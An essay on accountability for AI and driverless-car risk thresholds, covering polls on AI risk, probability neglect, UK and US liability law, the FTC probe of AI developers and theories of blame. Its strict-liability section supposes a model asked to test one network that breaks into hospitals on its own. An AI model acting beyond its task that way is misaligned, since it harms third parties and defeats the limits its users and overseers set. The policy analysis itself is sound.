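In September 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed Americans for Politico about the speed and safety of AI development. According to *民調：大多數美國人認為人工智能毀滅人類的風險真實存在* (2026), a report on the poll by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, and 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. 48% favored a pause, and 31% wanted development to continue. That same week, two Anthropic employees had publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. Polls taken during such a debate partly reflect it, though this one can't show how many respondents had that estimate in mind.

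The wording of poll questions seems to have affected measured support for a six-month pause on some AI development, which technology leaders called for in a 2023 letter. The polling company YouGov originally told respondents that more than 1,000 of these leaders had signed the letter, and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Support ranged from 58% to 61% across YouGov's versions of the question. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) used more neutral wording and found 51% support. A politician would see a mandate in 61% but not in 51%. The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

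Experts' answers also vary with the version of the question they are asked. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers reports a median answer of 5% for most versions of its question about extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% for one version.

### Is public fear a mistake or a value?

Some scholars think officials should give such answers little weight. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm, the legislators who respond to it and cautious regulators reinforce one another, so that society spends heavily on small dangers and neglects larger ones. One of his examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Spending another $9.3 million would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children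 played. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies.

The law professor Cass Sunstein gave a psychological explanation, which he called probability neglect. When a danger is vivid, people react to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. In one of his experiments, law students said how much they would pay to remove a small cancer risk. Those facing ten times the risk offered far less than ten times as much, and the two groups' offers were even closer when the cancer was described in terms that emphasized how painful it was. Sunstein therefore wanted experts to use cost-benefit analysis as a check on public fear.

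Fear can lead to deaths. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. Probability neglect is also a serious problem for the Australian survey. If people respond mainly to the word "catastrophe", they might support a ten-year delay just as strongly if it cut the risk only from 0.05% to 0.005%, and the ratio of 222 would be meaningless. The researchers could test this by giving different respondents different numbers.

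The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked with Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, replied that lay people often have different concerns from experts, not worse information. In their surveys in the late 1970s, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the lay people estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in a normal year than anything else on the list. They were worried about a disaster in a future year, and about a danger they had not chosen and could not control. Slovic found that experts' ratings mostly followed yearly deaths, a measure that leaves out those concerns and how fairly a risk is shared.

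In *Fear of Democracy*, a 2006 review of Sunstein's work, the law professor Dan Kahan, Slovic and others argued that people's views of a danger reflect their ideas of a good society, for instance how much they value individual freedom or equality. An expert who corrects those views as errors may be overruling the values behind them. Sunstein answered that many such disagreements are about facts, and that officials should respect people's values without acting on their factual mistakes.

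That distinction is sound, and officials can often apply it by giving people the facts and seeing whether they change their minds. A traveler who drove instead of flying to avoid terrorists wanted to survive but chose the more dangerous option, so better information should have changed the decision. Slovic's respondents already believed that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, so telling them that would not have changed their minds.

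Views about AI risk can combine factual beliefs with value judgments. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is nearly certain may be wrong about the facts, but someone who objects to any company imposing a 1% risk on people who never agreed to it is making no claim about the odds. Weighing every life equally is also a value judgment. An expert who does so would welcome a fleet of self-driving cars that saved lives overall but killed more pedestrians, while the Law Commissions thought those pedestrians would have a legitimate complaint.

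Kahan's argument is also a problem for surveys. If people judge dangers partly by what others like them think, a poll on AI risk may start to measure party loyalty once the parties take sides. Discussion among people with different outlooks can help participants separate their judgment of the risk from that loyalty, though even the workshops' casualty figures mostly strengthened the views people brought with them.

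### What an authority can fairly ask

People give their clearest answers on who should set and check a standard. Workshop participants wanted government to do it, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. Consultation can also show which harms people care about, whose risk officials have overlooked, and whether the public and the department understand a phrase the same way. These questions don't require anyone to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 0.05% risk.

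An authority could use surveys to rule out some risk limits, though getting a precise limit from the public is much harder. Suppose it asked several random groups whether they would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe, varying the benefits, the comparison and the order of the questions for each group. If most people in every group refused, an official who allowed a 1% risk would need a strong justification. If the majority answer changed between versions, that would show the public has no settled view on that figure, and someone would still have to choose the limit.

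A majority also can't consent on behalf of a minority that bears most of the risk. Drivers and non-drivers disagreed about how safe British roads already are, and a survey dominated by drivers would have hidden that disagreement. The department's researchers recruited the two groups separately. Anyone consulting the public on AI could do the same with, for example, people whose hospitals and water supplies are most exposed to cyberattacks.

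An authority may have good reasons to set the level of risk before inviting views on the details. Parliament had debated and passed the minimum standard for driverless cars, and 84 volunteers had no authority to overturn it. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explicitly presents the research as a study of how people perceive a standard already in law. Ministers could still have chosen a higher standard, and some participants asked for one, including one who wanted the cars to be "exceptionally careful and competent".

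The authority should say which parts are still open, and it shouldn't present answers about the details as consent to the level of risk. The workshop researchers recommended more work on how best to explain the benchmark, and the authority should be careful how it uses that work. The research can help officials learn what people misunderstand, but if they use it to find the wording that wins the most support, a later survey will measure how persuasive the wording was rather than how much risk the public accepts.

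AI companies have rarely asked the public how much risk it accepts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits developers that consult the public or seek guidance from regulators when defining their risk tolerance, and at least one developer scored zero on this criterion. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that acceptable levels of harm to human life should be decided through democratic deliberation, and that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over that decision. Before adopting a limit, a company could start by publishing the proposed limit, the benefits it expects and the limits it rejected, and asking people outside the company which limit they would choose.

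## Who has to answer for a threshold under each framing?

A company would have to answer for its threshold if its system later hurt someone, even if it had asked the public which threshold to adopt. Answering for a threshold means justifying it, showing that the system met it, and paying compensation or accepting punishment if harm follows anyway. A different body usually enforces each of these duties. Legislators and voters can challenge the threshold, regulators and outside experts can check the evidence, and courts handle most cases of harm.

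| Duty | Who has it if the threshold is a "finding" | Who has it if the threshold is a "choice" |
|---|---|---|
| Justifying the level | Nobody clearly, since the tests supposedly left no choice | The minister, legislature or company that chose it |
| Showing that the system met it | Whoever ran the tests and whoever relied on them | The same people |
| Answering for the harm | Whoever got the finding wrong, and if nobody did, the harm looks like bad luck | Those who chose the level must defend it, while the law determines who pays |

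The framing most affects who answers for the threshold's level, because an official who presents the level as a test result can refer every complaint to the testers. It has less effect on who answers for the evidence, which somebody has to produce either way. Who pays for the harm depends mainly on the law, as two hypothetical cases show.

### A car that met the standard kills a cyclist

Suppose Parliament has approved the statement of safety principles, and an authorized car kills a cyclist while driving itself. Cars of this type kill fewer people per mile than careful and competent drivers would.

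The Secretary of State has to justify the level of safety because he or she wrote the principles that both Houses approved. Members of Parliament can ask why ministers chose "equivalent" rather than "higher". A court could strike down principles that aimed below the minimum in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, but it would not normally choose between two levels that the Act allows. A minister who replies that the car passed its tests has given evidence that it meets the level, but has not explained why ministers chose that level.

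The minister who has to answer for a threshold may not be the one who chose it. Six people held the office between 2018, when the law commissions began their review, and the end of 2024. A successor can still explain the policy, but the risk of losing office does little to make ministers careful if they will have left before the first fatal crash.

The company behind the car, which the Act calls the authorized self-driving entity, is mainly responsible for producing evidence. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted the company to prove that its vehicle passes the self-driving test, with a documented safety argument and an assessment of the effects on different groups. The minister must then form an opinion on whether the car passes. After that, the company is responsible for making sure the car continues to pass.

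The insurer pays the cyclist's family first. Under a separate Act of 2018, the family doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault, although a court can reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, for instance by showing that the car was defective. The family gets the same amount whether ministers call the standard a technical finding or a value choice.

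Whether anyone faces a penalty is less certain. To withdraw the car's authorization against the company's wishes, the minister needs a reason beyond the death itself, such as a traffic infraction or evidence that the car no longer passes the self-driving test. The car has probably committed an infraction if a careful and competent driver, the benchmark criminal courts use, would have seen the cyclist and braked. The regulator could then fine the company even though its fleet is safer overall than careful drivers. If no driver could have avoided the collision, there may be nothing to penalize.

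By adopting the standard, ministers accept that some of these cars will make fatal mistakes, but the company can still face a penalty for each mistake. The company therefore has a reason to keep improving a car that already meets the standard.

The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but still has to insure it and make sure that children wear seat belts. Section 51 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires anyone who relies on this immunity in a criminal court to prove that it applies. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and they don't do so within a set period. Ministers have to make sure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that this period is long enough and that the car copes safely if nobody responds.

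Now suppose the company's own tests had shown that the car often missed cyclists at dusk, and the company left those results out of its application. Section 24 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it a crime to give the minister false or misleading information about safety, or to withhold information that the law requires. Section 25 adds a more serious offense, which applies if honest disclosure would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Prosecutors don't have to show that the car fell below the safety standard. Other sections cover the liability of senior managers and of the individual the company nominates to answer for its information.

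The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted a "no-blame safety culture that learns from mistakes", which is why companies face regulatory penalties for bad driving and criminal penalties for dishonesty. This makes sense because regulators depend on what companies tell them. A company would have a strong reason to hide its test results if it expected prosecution for every crash, and little reason to share them if it risked nothing by hiding them.

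### Criminals use a model rated below the threshold

In the second case, an American developer tests a new model, concludes that it does not give hackers "significant" help, and releases it without its strongest safeguards. Four months later, a gang uses the model to shut down a chain of hospitals. Twelve patients die, and the total loss is $400 million, including a value for those deaths.

The developer's executives set the level and decided that the model was below it. They answer to the board, but the board owes its legal duties to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must also weigh a public benefit and the interests of people whom the business affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balanced these interests, so the patients' families can't.

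Shareholders can also sue directors who ignore a critical risk in bad faith. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the directors settled such a case for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing itself, because the shareholders claimed that the directors had harmed the company.

No federal law sets a level of risk that developers must meet. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Trump administration already in effect requires approval before release, and its Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. In October the White House also ordered them to disclose incidents involving "rogue" AI immediately. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, called this order the closest the White House had come to a mandate. These measures give officials more information and influence. But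 approval without a statute provides weak accountability, because officials can approve a model without having to publish the risk level they applied or their reasons.

California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A developer that tested its model honestly and followed its framework owes no penalty.

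The attack would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because its toll falls below the law's minimum and the gang was directing the model. If the developer had broken its framework, the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.25% of the loss. State laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, while a federal discussion draft would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. Under that draft, the penalty for a violation lasting four months could reach about $120 million. None of these penalties would compensate the families, who would have to bring their own case.

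### Does meeting a standard protect a company?

The families could sue for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the deaths. The developer would reply that its model was below the threshold.

American courts usually treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care rather than a complete defense. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, barges sank in a storm that the tug crews could have avoided with working radios. Few tugs had them, but Judge Learned Hand found the tug owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company's own threshold should carry less weight than an industry's common practice, and much less than a law.

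In a 1947 case, Hand gave a formula for reasonable care. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. When a precaution would only make the accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose the developer could have spent $2 million on monitoring that cut the chance of the hospital attack by one percentage point. The expected saving is $4 million (1% of $400 million), so leaving the monitoring out was negligent, wherever the threshold was. If the monitoring would have cut the chance by only a quarter of a point, the expected saving is $1 million and leaving it out was reasonable.

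A jury that reasons this way asks whether the company should have taken one more precaution, much as British inspectors do when they decide what is "reasonably practicable". It never has to decide whether the model was above or below a threshold. Negligence law still makes developers answer for the level of risk they accept, but only after someone has been hurt, and one case at a time.

The families would face other obstacles. The gang's crime came between the release and the deaths, and courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for what another deliberately did. The developer would also argue that the gang could have used a rival's model. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that when a model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, courts should let the case reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. That would help plaintiffs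 more when the model itself misbehaves than when criminals direct it.

An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of judgments and costly settlements can push companies toward safer practices. Ramakrishnan points out that liability also discourages developers from investigating poorly understood risks and disclosing them. A developer's own test results and broken promises can be evidence against it, so its lawyers may prefer fewer tests and a looser threshold. The British candor offenses reduce this problem by punishing concealment directly. SB 53's reporting duties and ban on misleading statements have a similar but weaker effect.

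Legislators could also make compliance a real defense. Illinois SB 3444, a bill that OpenAI backed, would protect developers from liability for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to *Illinois bill could turn reports into immunity*. The developer would need to have published its safety reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The twelve families in the hospital case could still sue for ordinary carelessness because their disaster falls below the bill's thresholds, but the victims' families could not if the attack had killed 100 people. The rule would encourage publication, but victims of the worst disasters would have the weakest claims.

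### Paying for harm without fault

Under strict liability, it doesn't matter whether the developer took reasonable care. Kahn explains that the owner of a dangerous animal such as a tiger is often liable for anyone it hurts, however careful the owner was. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a customer had asked the model to test one company's network and it had broken into the hospitals on its own. The developer would have to pay, even if the model had been rated below the threshold. In the original case, the gang intended the attack but the developer did not, so the developer's liability would depend on whose intentions count.

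The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, proposes a model state bill that would make developers liable for catastrophic harm without requiring proof of negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The gang's involvement would then be less of an obstacle, but the families would still have to show that the attack counted as catastrophic. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Several senators from both parties want criminal as well as civil liability for those who make and use advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

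Strict liability would leave developers free to choose their own level of risk but make them pay for any harm that results. A commentary by LawAI argues that this need not stifle innovation, because developers would pay only for harm they cause. If their systems are worth more to society than they cost, developers should be able to afford the payments.

Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $16 trillion loss, the estimated American cost of COVID-19 that Anthropic cited. The expected loss to society is $16 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, about a sixteenth of the total. Besides liability, the SAFE AI Act would provide civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model.

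Compensation also doesn't require anyone to explain the accepted level of risk. The cyclist's family and the patients' families could be paid without learning why someone thought the risk was worth taking.

### Can a published threshold be deceptive?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has told investors that the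 investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

The FTC's investigation is the closest thing so far to a test of whether thresholds count as claims to consumers, though the agency has not accused either company of breaking the law or announced that it regards their thresholds that way. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. How far these rules apply depends on the kind of statement.

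| What a developer might publish | What could make it deceptive |
|---|---|
| We tested this model for hacking ability | The company didn't run the tests, or left out bad results |
| We won't release a model above this threshold without these safeguards | The company never meant to keep the promise, or broke it without telling anyone |
| The risk from this model is very low | The company didn't believe it, or had no reasonable basis for it |
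| The remaining risk is acceptable | Little, unless the company hid facts about how it reached that opinion |

A developer that presents its threshold as a finding takes on more legal risk than one that calls it a choice, because people can check a finding. The last row is the hardest to challenge, but an opinion doesn't fully protect the developer. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors on the day the FTC demanded testimony, so this rule could apply to any safety ratings in its offering documents.

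Anthropic described the staff survey behind its "very low" rating for automated research. That openness exposed the company to METR's criticism, but it also makes it harder to argue that Anthropic misled anyone about its method.

Deception law still does little to limit the level of risk a developer accepts. A developer that announced it would accept a 5% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and kept to that limit, would have deceived nobody. The FTC's power over unfair practices goes further, covering substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. To use this power against a threshold, the agency would have to weigh the risks and benefits itself, and a court would review the result. That would make a consumer protection agency responsible for a choice that Congress has not yet made.

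### Three theories about where blame goes

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood argued that officials often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, because people notice losses more than equal gains. Officials may hand risky decisions to others, or follow procedures so closely that nobody can fault them. British ministers agreed that the safety of driverless cars was a political matter, although Hood's theory implies that they would call it a technical one. Motor manufacturers had given them a way to do that by suggesting that the minister's decision should be a "mere formality". The law now makes each authorization depend on a minister's opinion.

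That counts against a strong version of Hood's theory, but the details fit the theory better. The draft principles contain no numbers, so a future minister will be able to argue that a particular car complied. In the hospital case, the executives can say they followed their framework, and if the rating was low, the framework may not have required the board's approval. A threshold may therefore help the people who apply it avoid blame, even if they wrote it themselves.

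The German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who was less interested in individual motives, used "organized irresponsibility" to mean that institutions can jointly create a danger while their own rules of proof prevent any one of them from being held responsible. In one of his examples, a glass factory polluted a Bavarian town, but other glassworks nearby released the same substances. The more polluters there were, the harder it was to convict any one of them. The hospital case can also end with no institution held responsible. The developer followed its framework, the attorney general found no violation, the board owed the patients nothing, and the gang could have used a rival's model.

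Beck's account fits the cyclist's case poorly, because British law names someone in advance. The Act requires each authorized car to have a responsible company at all times, and a public register records which one. The insurer pays without waiting for anyone to determine the causes. Organized irresponsibility therefore depends partly on how legislators write the rules. It is harder to prevent when the danger comes from several developers together, since no single company is responsible for the total.

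*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. That person shields the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields its passengers from impact. The Uber crash in Arizona supports the theory. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the test operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but they also criticized Uber's safety culture.

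The immunity in the British Act seems designed to prevent such an outcome, though it may shift blame to someone else. A car without a user-in-charge will need a licensed operator, whose staff respond to alerts from a remote center. The law commissions reported that people in such jobs complain of boredom, inattention and motion sickness, and that video makes distances hard to judge. If a remote worker reacts too slowly, the company may find it easier to blame that worker than its software. Elish's theory fits the hospital case less well, because the people nearest the harm are criminals who deserve the blame. But punishing them may seem to settle the matter, so that nobody asks whether the developer accepted too much risk.

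### Findings that fail and choices that last

A technical framing can also expose responsibility, because a technical claim can turn out to be false and authorities can punish people for making it. American law limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit. In 2015 regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to pass the laboratory test while emitting up to 40 times the limit on the road. The company later pleaded guilty and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and an American court sent one of its managers to prison for seven years. Prosecutors could prove the fraud because the limit was a number and the test was public. Proving it would have been much harder if the law had only required emissions to be "acceptable".

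Nobody in that case had to justify the limit. A limit that politicians openly set can also go unexamined for a long time. In 1967 Parliament set Britain's drink-driving limit at 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 milliliters of blood. In 2010 a government-commissioned review recommended lowering it to 50, but ministers declined. Scotland lowered its limit in 2014, while England and Wales kept the old one for more than half a century. Elected politicians were responsible for the limit throughout, and voters could in theory have removed them over it. But a general election covers everything a government does, so one safety limit rarely affects the result.

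The same could happen with driverless cars. The Act requires yearly assessments of the vehicles but sets no date by which ministers have to reconsider the safety principles. A minister could report each year that the cars meet the standard without having to explain why the standard is still right.
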